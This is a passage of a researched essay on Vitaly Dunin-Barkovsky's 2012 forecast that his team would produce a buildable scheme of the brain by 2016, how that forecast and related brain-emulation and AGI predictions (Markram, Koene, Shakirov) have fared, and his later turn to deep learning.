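# Vitaly Dunin-Barkovsky's forecasts for a reverse-engineered brain and human-level AI, and how they have fared

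## Dunin-Barkovsky, the 2045 movement and the 2012 forecast

Vitaly Lvovich Dunin-Barkovsky (he signs his English papers Witali Dunin-Barkowski) is a Russian researcher in neuroinformatics, the study of how nervous systems process information and of artificial systems that work similarly. He is a doctor of physical and mathematical sciences, the founder of the Russian Neuroinformatics Association, and a theorist of the cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. In 2012 he headed the neuroinformatics department at the Center for Optical-Neural Technologies, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for systems research. He also led a project to reverse-engineer the human brain, and announced that his team expected to have a scheme of the brain that could be built by January 2016. No such scheme had appeared by that date. In later years he put his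 hopes in deep learning and wrote that human-level AI was near, without naming a year.

The Russia 2045 movement, which aims to move human minds into artificial bodies by 2045, funded the brain project. Its dates are easy to confuse with Dunin-Barkovsky's, partly because the same name covered several different goals.

### Understanding a brain, copying a brain, building an intelligence

Reverse-engineering the brain means working out how its mechanisms produce intelligence, well enough to build them artificially. The result would be knowledge of brains in general rather than of one person's brain, so it would contain nobody's memories.

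Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. In *Global Future 2045*, his review of the movement's 2013 congress, the neuroscientist Randal Koene reserved "simulation" for a generic model and "emulation" for a model of a single case, such as an implant that behaves like one patient's lost tissue. An emulator needs a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The map shows which cells can influence which, but not what each cell does with the signals it receives. Koene's plan therefore adds "system identification", in which researchers record the inputs and outputs of a piece of tissue and fit a model that turns one into the other.

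Human-level AI is AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Dunin-Barkovsky uses "strong AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for the same thing.

Achieving one of these goals need not achieve the others. A team that had reverse-engineered the brain could by definition build something intelligent, so human-level AI would follow. But a machine might match people at every task by means that reveal nothing about neurons. A faithful emulation of someone's brain would have that person's abilities, but its makers might understand it no better than they understood the original. Koene makes the same point when reporting the congress talk by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, saying that nothing in theory forbids copying a human mind, but that copying it is not the same as fully understanding it or advancing AI. A forecast about one goal is therefore poor evidence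 about another, and each forecast has to be tested separately.

### The movement's calendar

Dmitry Itskov, a Russian internet entrepreneur, founded Russia 2045, which later became the 2045 Initiative, in February 2011. A year later it had more than 15,000 supporters, according to *Международный конгресс «Глобальное будущее 2045»* (Тучина, 2012), M. E. Tuchina's report in a Russian philosophy journal on the movement's first congress. The movement's main technical programme, Avatar, had four stages.

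| Stage | Goal | The movement's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar A | A humanoid robot that a person steers through a brain–computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into commands | 2015–2020 |
| Avatar B | A life-support system for a living human brain, linked to a robot body | 2020–2025 |
| Avatar C | A computer model of the brain and of consciousness, with a way to transfer a personality into it | 2030–2035 |
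| Avatar D | A body resembling a hologram | by 2045 |

The movement missed the dates for the first two stages.

The year 2045 came from futurism rather than neuroscience. Frank Tobe, in Robohub's *Global Future 2045 takes a hard look at today* (2013), traced it to the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computers to overtake the power of the human brain in that year. At the Moscow congress of February 2012, the astrophysicist Alexander Panov reached a similar date by a different method. He and the Australian scholar Graeme Snooks had independently concluded that each great phase in the history of life and civilisation lasts about a third as long as the one before. If one phase lasts T years, all the later ones together last T/3 + T/9 + T/27 and so on, which adds up to T/2. The series therefore ends at a definite point, which Panov placed around the middle of this century.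 His extrapolation does not include an estimate of how long it would take to work out the cerebral cortex.

Dunin-Barkovsky expected the brain to be understood well before 2045, the movement's horizon. His work belonged to the third stage, which Itskov described as reverse engineering in Fight Aging!'s *An Interview With Dmitry Itskov of Russia 2045*. Dunin-Barkovsky told the Moscow congress that 2013 would be spent analysing experimental data on how the brain works and 2014 identifying and describing its principles, and that he hoped to have an adequate scheme of the brain by the end of 2015. Another speaker, Alexander Galushkin, had promised that his group would have hardware ready by then to run the scheme on. Dunin-Barkovsky thought that a full-scale working model would "probably" be assembled no later than 2021, some ten years before the start of his sponsors' window for Avatar C. Part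 of the gap arose because Avatar C also required the transfer of a personality, which his scheme did not.

### The abstract of June 2012

Four months later, on 13 June 2012, he gave his reasons at a seminar in Moscow's Institute of Philosophy. НСМИИ РАН (2012), the Academy of Sciences' council on the methodology of artificial intelligence, circulated the invitation with his abstract, which is barely more than a page long.

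Two roads lead to AGI, he wrote. On the first, programmers and knowledge engineers try to construct a system whose intelligence compares with their own. On the second, researchers analyse the mechanisms of the human brain in detail and reproduce them artificially. His group, the David Marr laboratory of the Russia 2045 movement, had taken the second road. (Marr was the British theorist who in 1969 proposed how the cerebellum might learn movements, so the name was a natural choice for a cerebellum specialist.)

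Deep learning, the method that came to dominate AI, does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it requires neither knowledge engineers to write in the knowledge nor a deciphered brain. It trains artificial neural networks of many layers by adjusting their connections from examples. The standard method is backpropagation, which sends the output error back through the layers to correct each connection. A large language model is a very large network that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions. Dunin-Barkovsky later came round to deep learning. He also attaches special weight to language, which he calls the "second signal system", Ivan Pavlov's term, and considers to be what makes intelligence human. None of this appears in the 2012 abstract, in which the problem to solve was the brain itself.

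He singled out the project's openly stated aim of finishing in a short time and its reliance, as far as possible, on human brainpower. A hand-picked team of 21 physicists would attack the problem together. They were to have broad backgrounds and good professional standing, but needed no knowledge of neuroscience beyond what a general education supplies. At the end of the abstract, the group said it expected to obtain a scheme of the brain's operation, suitable for artificial implementation, by January 2016.

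This agrees with the "end of 2015" he had given in February, which rules out a slip of the pen or a reporter's error. Together, the two statements also imply that he had in mind an effort of 63 person-years, with twenty-one people working through 2013, 2014 and 2015. According to Koene's review, by 2013 more than a thousand research groups were using the tools of a single laboratory, Ed Boyden's at MIT, to study and engineer brain circuits. Dunin-Barkovsky cannot have expected his physicists to do more experimental work than all those groups. He must have been betting that most of the necessary data already existed and that somebody still had to think them through.

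### An engineering problem for physicists

He argued that understanding the brain's mechanisms is essentially a highly complex engineering task, and that narrow specialists cannot solve engineering problems in a field whose boundaries are not fixed in advance. Because all engineering rests on the physics of the processes involved, he hoped physicists would be the most useful people for the work. He thought it could do without professional mathematicians at this stage because it would require no fundamentally new mathematical theory. He added that physicists had made many of the basic discoveries in physiology, and named Helmholtz, Hodgkin and Huxley, Crick, Brindley, Marr and Hopfield.

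This argument relies heavily on calling the task "engineering", and that label is doubtful. Someone who takes apart a rival's engine knows roughly what engines are for and can assume that a designer divided the work among parts for a reason. Koene, who supported the movement, observed that biological systems are nothing like that. Evolution did not build them for easy access or diagnosis, their components and functions are obscure, and many of their mechanisms depend on one another. Dunin-Barkovsky partly concedes the point when he places the problem in a field with no boundaries fixed in advance. Such work is usually called research, and it is hard to schedule. He also did not derive his date from anything measurable. He cited no rate of progress and gave no list of subproblems with an estimate for each. The February plan simply allots one year each to the data, the principles and the scheme.

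Dunin-Barkovsky asserted without argument that no new mathematics would be needed. He may be right, but the people he disagreed with had thought about this point for decades, and the abstract gives no reason to prefer his view to theirs.

His list of physicists is weaker evidence than it looks. Crick and Hopfield came from physics, but Helmholtz trained as a physician and moved to physics in mid-career, Hodgkin, Huxley and Brindley were physiologists, and Marr had studied mathematics. Most of them still brought a physicist's habits to living tissue, which is perhaps all he meant. Hodgkin and Huxley worked out how a nerve impulse travels by measuring electric currents in the squid's giant nerve fibre, and they knew their physiology thoroughly. Their example supports hiring people who are good at physics, but not the idea that neuroscience is optional. The discoveries on the list also concern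 particular mechanisms, and none comes close to a scheme of the whole brain. And because the list includes only successes, it leaves out everyone with the same training who studied the brain and made no important discovery.

### Gelfand's objection

The abstract cites a 2010 article in which Yuri Arshavsky, whom Dunin-Barkovsky calls his mentor in physiology, endorsed Israel Gelfand's frequent saying that the mathematical apparatus for understanding the brain does not yet exist and will not exist for a very long time. Gelfand was one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, and from the late 1950s he also ran a seminar and two research groups in neurophysiology. Arshavsky had worked with him for about thirty years.

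*Gelfand on mathematics and neurophysiology*, an English text with nearly the same title, gives Gelfand's reasons. In it, Arshavsky recalls that many mathematicians, physicists and engineers came to neurophysiology around 1960. Information theory, game theory and the theory of automata were new, and fine electrodes had just shown that neurons signal to one another with impulses of constant size. It was tempting to treat the neuron as a two-state switch and the brain as a large computing machine. Gelfand shared the interest but grew more disappointed the deeper he went. He held that modern mathematics had developed in close contact with physics and engineering, while the processes in a nervous system are far more complex than physical ones. A modeller who uses the existing mathematical language therefore tends to simplify the biology until it fits. Gelfand thought good models were more dangerous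 than bad ones, because success tempts researchers to extend the starting assumptions far beyond the range where they apply.

Gelfand also complained that neuroscientists described the brain only in terms of electrical spikes and the connections between cells. He didn't expect this to explain the higher, cognitive functions. He suspected that much of the brain's work happens inside neurons, and used to ask his young colleagues whether they really believed that neurons had only electrical potentials and no "soul". The word was a metaphor for his idea that single cells at the highest levels might be complex units with functions of their own.

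If Gelfand was right, the Marr laboratory had misunderstood the problem. Dunin-Barkovsky wanted physicists because physics underlies every engineering process, while Gelfand thought the mistake lay in habits of description borrowed from physics. On his view, the project also looks like a repeat of something that far more people had tried during his early years as a neurophysiologist. Dunin-Barkovsky could have answered that recording methods were now better and computing power vastly greater, but that argument is not in the abstract.

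This objection is a judgement from experience, however, and nobody had proved that existing mathematics must fall short. Arshavsky himself adds "at least at present" when he writes that fruitful hypotheses about the nervous system take the form of general ideas, unlike the mathematical models of physics. His best example also partly supports Dunin-Barkovsky. Gelfand and his student Mikhail Tsetlin proposed that the higher levels of the motor system send general commands to semi-independent subsystems, which organise the details of muscle and joint control themselves. That idea led Grigori Orlovsky, Fiodor Severin and Mark Shik to an area in the brain stem of the cat. When they stimulated it with a simple electric current in animals without cerebral hemispheres, the animals walked or ran, depending on the strength of the current. Gelfand, an outsider from mathematics, had helped physiology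 advance, as Dunin-Barkovsky was counting on outsiders to do. But Gelfand worked within a physiology group, and his idea explained a piece of locomotion, which is a much smaller problem than intelligence.

### The other sceptics, and his answer

Mikhail Ugryumov, a member of the Academy, published a comment alongside Arshavsky's article, and Dunin-Barkovsky reports that it expressed complete agreement. His one-sentence summary gives none of Ugryumov's reasons, so the comment adds a respected supporter to Gelfand's side but no new argument.

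The fourth sceptic, Stuart Firestein, may not have been one. Dunin-Barkovsky complains that pessimism about understanding biology has become fashionable, and takes as his example an article by Firestein, who chaired the biology department at Columbia University. According to Dunin-Barkovsky, Firestein neither understands nor tries to understand most scientific papers, and picks research topics by "aggressive ignorance" and possible practical use. Firestein's article, *What Science Wants to Know* in Scientific American, is milder and rather cheerful. He admits that papers in immunology and cell biology mystify him, as do "some papers" in neurobiology, his own field. He concludes that scientists should talk about their questions more than their facts, and praises a "cultivated, high-quality ignorance", by which he means being aware of what one doesn't know. He doesn't use the phrase "aggressive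 ignorance", advise choosing topics for their usefulness, or suggest that the brain is beyond understanding. Dunin-Barkovsky also contrasts this attitude with the spirit of physics, but Firestein cites a physicist in support of it, James Clerk Maxwell, whom he calls probably the greatest between Newton and Einstein.

Dunin-Barkovsky replied to Gelfand, Arshavsky and Ugryumov that their estimate was directly opposed to his team's "creed" (*simvol very*, the Russian term for a confession of faith). He put the phrase in quotation marks himself, so he knew he was making a statement of faith. He then cited their pessimism as a further reason to recruit physicists. This is a sensible way to choose a team, because people who are sure that the tools do not exist are unlikely to spend three years looking for the answer, but it is not evidence that the answer was three years away.

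### The second congress, June 2013

A year later he reported on the project, by then called ReBrain.2045, at the movement's second congress in New York. Koene and Tuchina summarised the talk in a Russian review in *О новой стратегии развития человечества* (Куне and Тучина, 2013). Dunin-Barkovsky appeared as head of an "internet laboratory" and gave the talk with a colleague, K. Solovyova. The group now planned to obtain, by 2016, the basic data for building a working prototype of an artificial human brain. It had already formulated the main principles by which the cortex and the cerebellum process information.

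This can be read as a retreat from the February 2012 timetable, which put the analysis of data in the first year and a finished scheme at the end of 2015. The goal for 2016 is now a set of data. But "data" may mean the specifications an engineer needs before building anything, in which case the new goal is nearly the same as the old one. That reading fits better with the claim about principles, which were originally due only in 2014. If the principles had been found by June 2013, the project was running early. The review does not describe them.

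Small differences of wording in such reports are weak evidence, as three versions of a forecast that Koene made at the same congress show. In his English review, he judged that by 2018 it would be feasible to start a project to analyse and emulate the brain of the fruit fly. In the Russian review that he signed with Tuchina, a project to analyse and emulate the nervous system of insects "will be realised" by 2018. Dambrot (2013), in *The world according to Itskov*, a report for the news site Phys.org, gave 2018 as the projected date for successfully emulating the fly's brain, not for starting the work.

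The other brain emulation specialists who spoke in New York assured the audience of results within two or three decades. They aimed to copy a particular brain, so their estimates neither confirm nor contradict Dunin-Barkovsky's. In the summer of 2013, his deadline was still 2016, two and a half years away.

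## What became of the forecast for the brain

The deadline fell in January 2016. On 5 January, Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience published *Models of Innate Neural Attractors and Their Applications for Neural Information Processing* (2016), by Solovyeva, Karandashev and colleagues, which shows what Dunin-Barkovsky's group had been working on. He is the last of its four authors, and the first, Ksenia Solovyeva, had given the New York talk with him. Solovyeva and colleagues had written a preprint by August 2015. Part of the work went back to the movement's project. In a 2013 Russian paper on an earlier version of one of the models, Solovyeva listed an organisation called "Mir 2045" among her affiliations.

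### What the attractor paper achieved

An attractor network is a set of model neurons that settles by itself into one of a limited number of stable patterns, called attractors. In the simplest version, each neuron is either on or off. The neurons take turns updating. Each adds up the signals it receives from the others and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold, or off if it doesn't. The overall pattern keeps changing until it reaches an attractor, which further updates leave unchanged. Many starting patterns lead to the same attractor, so a network that receives a distorted version of a familiar input can still settle into the right pattern. This is why Marr, and later John Hopfield, used such networks as models of memory.

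The attractors are isolated in some networks, while in others they form a chain in which neighbouring patterns differ by only two neurons, because one neuron becomes inactive at one end of the active group and another becomes active at the other end. The active group is then a "bump" that can be anywhere along a line or ring. Its position can represent a continuous quantity, such as the direction an animal's head points.

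Modellers usually obtain such a network by connecting neighbouring neurons or by letting experience form the connections. Solovyeva and colleagues proposed that the wiring might be inborn. In their model, they arranged "molecular markers" in a ring and assigned them to neurons at random. Neurons with markers close together on the ring excite each other, and all other pairs inhibit each other. In their main example, 300 neurons shared 900 markers, three each, and about 15 neurons were active at any time.

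To count the stable patterns, they made the neurons tire, so that the bump slid from each pattern to the next. It returned to its starting point after 1,225 time steps. Over short intervals, the number of neurons that differed from the starting pattern grew by 1.47 per step, so a full circuit involved about 1,800 changes (1,225 × 1.47). Neighbouring patterns differ by two neurons, so the ring held about 900 patterns, three times the number of neurons. With six markers per neuron the bump still went round in order, but with seven or eight it began to jump.

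Other experiments tested possible uses for such networks. One network of 300 neurons had 100 isolated attractors. Before training, it made noisy inputs worse because the noise could push it into the wrong pattern. After training, it tolerated noise of up to about 50%, which neurons without mutual connections did not. Another network learned to represent an angle, so that neighbouring angles evoked neighbouring patterns on the ring. The bump also travelled round a network of 600 somewhat more realistic neurons that fire in pulses.

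This is respectable theory, and neuroscientists have since established that brains build and use continuous attractors. But the Japanese theorist Shun-ichi Amari had already described bump networks in 1977. The group added the markers, which it tested only on a computer.

This was still far from a scheme of the brain. The authors hoped that the brain relies on a large but not huge number of circuit principles, "say, < 1000", and suggested completing its reverse engineering by finding them one by one. Attractor networks were part of the set. To find a thousand principles in the three years of the 2012 plan, the group would have needed almost one a day. The paper doesn't list the others or explain how such circuits would combine to produce thought or language. It offers a metaphor, "clock-brain machinery", in which rings of activity drive one another like gear wheels, but the authors warn that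 this would not cover everything a brain does.

They also wrote that there was "still a long way to go" before new principles were discovered and used in artificial minds. That is hard to reconcile with the group's statement in June 2013 that it had already formulated the main principles of the cortex and the cerebellum. They do not mention the forecast, but they come close to admitting that it had failed. Dunin-Barkovsky had also forecast a full-scale working model for 2021, and that year passed without one.

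### A forecast that was not his

Another Russian forecast appeared six weeks later. In RUSSOFT's *Is Terminator back?*, dated 19 February 2016, unnamed "developers" expected to create thinking machines in five to six years (2021 or 2022). The machines would reason by deduction and induction and far outperform deep neural networks. The scientists quoted were speaking to the news outlet Russia Beyond the Headlines, so the text probably first appeared there.

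Nothing in the article connects Dunin-Barkovsky with the estimate, though its 2021 date is easily confused with his. Alexey Semyanov of Lobachevsky University headed the programme. Boris Gutkin of the Higher School of Economics worked on the mathematics, and Konstantin Anokhin's team at the Kurchatov Institute studied memory. Semyanov's group also had a different idea of what earlier projects had missed. It focused on astrocytes, non-neuronal brain cells that signal through calcium rather than electrical impulses. The programme's estimate failed too. The machines that learned to reason in the following years used deep neural networks, the technology that the developers had expected to surpass.

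### How much of a brain has a map

In his plan, Dunin-Barkovsky assumed that most of the necessary data already existed. In 2012 the only animal with a complete connectome was the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews what neuroscientists have mapped and recorded since then in five species. The table combines its findings with neuron counts from the web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

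| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to single synapses | Neurons recorded at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | complete, in about ten datasets | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing under way | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million, or 1% |
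| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | very small samples, in hospital patients |

The field has advanced most with the fruit fly. On 3 September 2026, Michał Januszewski and Viren Jain announced a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map to date, in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. It covers all 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A map of a female brain had come out in 2024, based on images that another team published in 2018. Koene's 2013 forecast, which exists in different versions, was about right if he meant that a project to emulate the fly's brain could start by 2018, but wrong if he meant that it would succeed by then.

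The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a large American project on the visual cortex. The cubic millimetre contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, people have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells.

Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, or roughly $100–300 per neuron. Newer software has since cut the proofreading cost for cubic-millimetre samples to about that of imaging, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Completing a map of the mouse brain therefore seems to depend on money and time.

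### Why a wiring map is not a working scheme

Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm, which shows that a map is not enough. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls but does not learn or follow a scent as real worms do.

Electron microscopes show where neurons touch but reveal little about which chemicals a synapse uses, which receptors detect them or which ion channels a cell has. These determine how strong a connection is and how readily a neuron fires. A modeller has to guess the missing values, and many different guesses fit the same map of connections. Recording the living brain rules out some guesses, but passive recordings often fit several models, so researchers also need to stimulate neurons one by one and see what happens.

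According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and co-workers did this in the worm by activating neurons with light and measuring how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release molecules that act on cells with which they have no synapse. These results, from the simplest brain that anyone has mapped, are good evidence for Gelfand's complaint that spikes and connections leave out too much.

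The most publicised attempt of 2026 ran into the same difficulty. In March the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The company called it a full brain emulation, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system. The brain is a network of about 140,000 simplified neurons with the fly's wiring. Every 15 milliseconds the program feeds it signals from the virtual body, reads the activity of a handful of the thousand or more neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "walk". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The fly's vision has almost no effect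 on its behaviour, and learning and hormonal changes are largely missing.

Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington posted a preprint on a project begun in December, in which it attached a simulated worm's brain to a virtual fly's body. An artificial network, trained by trial and error, translated the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the hybrid walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network might do as well. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

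So a walking body is poor evidence that its brain model is accurate. The wiring model Eon used has better support from work without a body, in which Shiu and others correctly predicted how particular circuits respond during feeding and grooming. That is progress on a few circuits in an insect, but it is far from knowing how the insect's whole brain works.

Work on human brains has moved towards models that learn from recordings. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), researchers plan to collect data for five years and train a model on it, though there are doubts about whether the project is feasible or would be useful. Even a model that predicted brain activity well would not by itself be a reverse-engineered brain.

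### The microprocessor test

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether neuroscientists would understand a brain even if they had all the data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors. They had its complete wiring diagram and a simulation that let them record every transistor while the chip ran a video game (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall). Unlike a brain, the chip is already understood by engineers.

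Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a neurologist studies the effects of brain damage. Disabling some of them stopped only one of the games. These transistors do basic operations that one game happened to need, so it would be wrong to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording then looked for transistors whose switching tracked the brightness of the screen, as physiologists look for neurons that respond to a stimulus. They found some, but learned little from them about how the chip makes a picture. Analyses of rhythms and of the flow of signals gave similar results. With these methods they found plenty of structure, but not the organisation that an engineer would describe, with its registers, arithmetic unit and clock.

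Some of the methods may work better on a brain than on a chip, because brains work in parallel and tolerate damage, while a chip does one thing after another and often fails completely when one part breaks. The experiment also partly supports Dunin-Barkovsky, because it suggests that more data will not help much without the right ideas, and he had recruited physicists to find those ideas. But it makes his schedule look less realistic, because he gave his team a year to identify the brain's principles, and methods that neuroscientists had developed over decades could not recover the principles of a chip that plays Donkey Kong.

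### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne with far more funding, had made a similar promise in 2009, when he said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. His Blue Brain Project, started in 2005, took the opposite approach to Dunin-Barkovsky's. It aimed to put as much biological detail as possible into a computer and let the brain's behaviour emerge, without first working out the principles. The result would have been a generic brain, not a copy of a particular person's.

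In 2013 the European Union made this approach central to its Human Brain Project, which had a budget of about €1 billion over a decade. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticized the project's management and what they considered too narrow an approach, and threatened a boycott. Many thought a simulation on this scale was premature because nobody knew enough about the brain's parts or how to tell whether the result was right. An independent review largely upheld the complaints about management, and Markram lost his leading role.

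By 2015 his team had simulated about 31,000 neurons of a young rat's cortex. The ten years ran out in 2019 and the European Human Brain Project ended in 2023, with no simulated human brain. The project did leave useful tools and data. The failure of one method does not prove that another would fail, but a large budget and hundreds of specialists were not enough to meet a ten-year deadline, and Dunin-Barkovsky had allowed three years and 21 people.

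### When neuroscientists expect an emulation

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024. They asked by what year someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human, so closely that the copy's behaviour could not be told from the original's. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. The median answers were:

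| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The typical respondent thus expected an emulated worm in the year by which the 2045 movement hoped to have moved human minds into artificial bodies. They gave the emulation of a human only a 10% chance by a date forty years after the movement's window for Avatar C ends. The question was about copying a particular brain, so the answers don't directly test Dunin-Barkovsky's forecast.

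The dates are also uncertain. Only 7% of the computational and systems neuroscientists and 12% of the memory specialists who received the survey responded. Respondents had to choose from a short list of years, which jumped from 2095 to 2125. About 70% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of connections, but they did not agree on what level of detail someone would have to measure to read out a memory. That makes it hard to estimate how much work an emulation would take, let alone when somebody will finish it.

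Optimists reply that past failures are a poor guide because the field has changed. According to an article from the State of Brain Emulation project, there was not even a computer model of a worm when Blue Brain began, but there are now reconstructed insect brains and several prototype models. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for the zebrafish larva. The project's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that a human simulation is probably a few decades away. Some of the optimists have a stake in the matter. Shiu, for example, an author of the State of Brain Emulation report, holds shares in Eon.

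On small brains, the two sides may differ more in their definitions than in their expectations. The survey's standard was a copy that behaves just like the original. Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation, and state that a model can meet it without being accurate. A fly model might meet their standard in the 2030s and still fail the survey's. The two sides disagree more substantially about larger brains, and there the optimists' own evidence gives reason for caution. Mapping is getting cheaper, but researchers cannot yet work out from a map what the neurons do, and physical limits may prevent them from ever recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain. The optimists propose learning the link between structure and activity in small animals, where both can be measured, and then applying it to larger ones, though nobody has yet shown that this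 works.

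## His turn to deep learning and later statements on human-level AI

In 2016, the year the forecast for the brain failed, Vladimir Shakirov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, a future co-author of Dunin-Barkovsky's, published a dated forecast for AI. In *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (Shakirov, 2016), he wrote that superhuman AI was "reasonably possible" within five to ten years, between 2021 and 2026. Shakirov wrote the review alone, and none of Dunin-Barkovsky's own statements from 2019 to 2023 gives a year, so the estimate is only Shakirov's.

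### Shakirov's five to ten years

Shakirov's main evidence was a trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts the next word. A model with a perplexity of 27 is as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among 27 words. He reasoned that any error of grammar or logic in a model's text means the model gave too much probability to a wrong word, so text from a model with low enough perplexity would have to make sense. In one paper from February 2016, enlarging a network from 256 to 1,024 hidden neurons had cut its perplexity from 38 to 27. Shakirov extrapolated to larger networks, combinations of several networks and more text, and estimated a perplexity "well below 10".

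Shakirov based the human level on Claude Shannon's estimate that a character of English carries at least 0.648 bits of information for a human reader. At 5.5 characters per word, including the space, that gives a perplexity of 2^(0.648 × 5.5), or 11.8. But this is the best score people could have. Shannon's upper estimate of 1.3 bits gives about 140 by the same formula, so the models of 2016 were already within the human range. Shakirov's table also lists a perplexity of 8 for a model of helpdesk conversations, which are presumably easy to predict. Passing 11.8 would therefore not have shown much. The idea that better prediction brings better reasoning, which is the more interesting half of the argument, doesn't depend on that threshold.

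He also estimated that about 70% of the cortex deals with vision, speech and learning from reward, where neural networks already performed at about human level. Another 10% controls movement, and the last 20% handles complex reasoning, language and the use of tools. The cortex has much the same structure everywhere, so he saw no reason why the remainder should be much harder. Networks had needed less than three years to go from winning ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, to beating people at it, and he expected human-level reasoning to take about as long. But the share of the cortex an ability uses doesn't show how hard that ability is to reproduce, and labelling photographs is a small part of what the visual cortex does. Chimpanzees also have a fairly uniform cortex but can't talk, so a uniform structure doesn't make all abilities about equally hard.

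Shakirov thought money was no obstacle, since a billion dollars would pay for 64,000 graphics processors and 2,000 trained researchers. He also cited Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, whose forecast at the end of 2011 peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028. He contrasted this with the view of Andrew Ng, who spoke of hundreds of years. He thought the better arguments might outweigh the others by only 60% to 40%, and asked for a paper like his that reached a different conclusion. He meant his paper as a warning, and put the chance of human extinction within ten years of human-level AI at something like 75–99%.

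Two years later, *Review of State-of-the-Art in Deep Learning Artificial Intelligence* (Shakirov, Solovyeva and Dunin-Barkowski, 2018) again compared language models with Shannon's lower bound and discussed the risks of AI. Its abstract includes the comparison but gives no timetable for human-level AI.

### The Sputnik precedent

Dunin-Barkovsky's fullest account of his new position is *A Way toward Human Level Artificial Intelligence* (Dunin-Barkowski and Shakirov, 2019), published on 8 May 2019. The paper presents ideas from two years of work on the problem with "minimal resources". It begins with forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which range from zero years (it already exists in some secret place) to infinity (it is impossible).

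They wrote that part of the problem is the lack of a rigorous definition of AGI. Several systems had passed the Turing test, which they thought had lost its practical value. A newer definition, an intelligence "not weaker than any human intelligence", would let a jury of experts compare candidates but doesn't help an engineer build one. This didn't worry them much, because aviation had also developed without a definition. They dated the first real aeroplanes only to the First World War, although the Wright brothers flew in December 1903 and others had flown before them, so the date of the first aeroplane depends on what counts as one.

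That explains only some of the spread, since two people can agree on what AGI is and still disagree about whether it is five years away or impossible. The comparison with aviation is also too favorable to AI, because anyone could see whether a machine had left the ground.

The paper then cites Sputnik as a precedent. By its account, "optimistic" forecasters at the start of 1957 expected artificial satellites within the next 50 years, and Sputnik flew on 4 October. This account is odd because the United States had announced in July 1955 that it would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, which ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union announced its own plans within days, and people who followed rocketry expected a launch at about the time it happened.

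Even taken at face value, Sputnik's early success is almost no evidence about AGI. The paper uses the case because it came early, and a pessimist could instead choose fusion power or the scheme of the brain promised for January 2016. Sputnik shows at most that a cautious forecast may turn out wrong. The engineers of 1957 also knew the laws of motion and could measure the thrust of their rockets, so they could list what remained to be done. Nobody had such a list for AGI, as the paper itself insists. The paper also grants that there are "real grounds" for the pessimists' standard complaint that AI's promoters have promised AGI before and failed to deliver.

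### Pavlov and deep learning

Their positive case starts with Ivan Pavlov, the physiologist who trained dogs to salivate at a signal that food was coming. Pavlov thought that large numbers of interacting conditioned reflexes could explain human intelligence. The authors thought deep learning had "actually proved" him right. In their view, it had become clear since 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, that simple, gradual changes to many connections can produce intelligent behaviour.

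*Современный передовой уровень искусственного интеллекта для умной медицины* (Kolesnichenko, Martynov and colleagues, 2019), a Russian article on AI in medicine that Shakirov co-wrote, gives the wording of what Dunin-Barkovsky called the "Pavlov principle". Under this principle, each connection in a network changes gradually as a function of local signals, which are an error signal and the activity of the two neurons it joins, and the network arrives at error-free operation as it runs. The article calls him the founder of the Russian school of AI and the scientific head of iPavlov, a Russian AI project.

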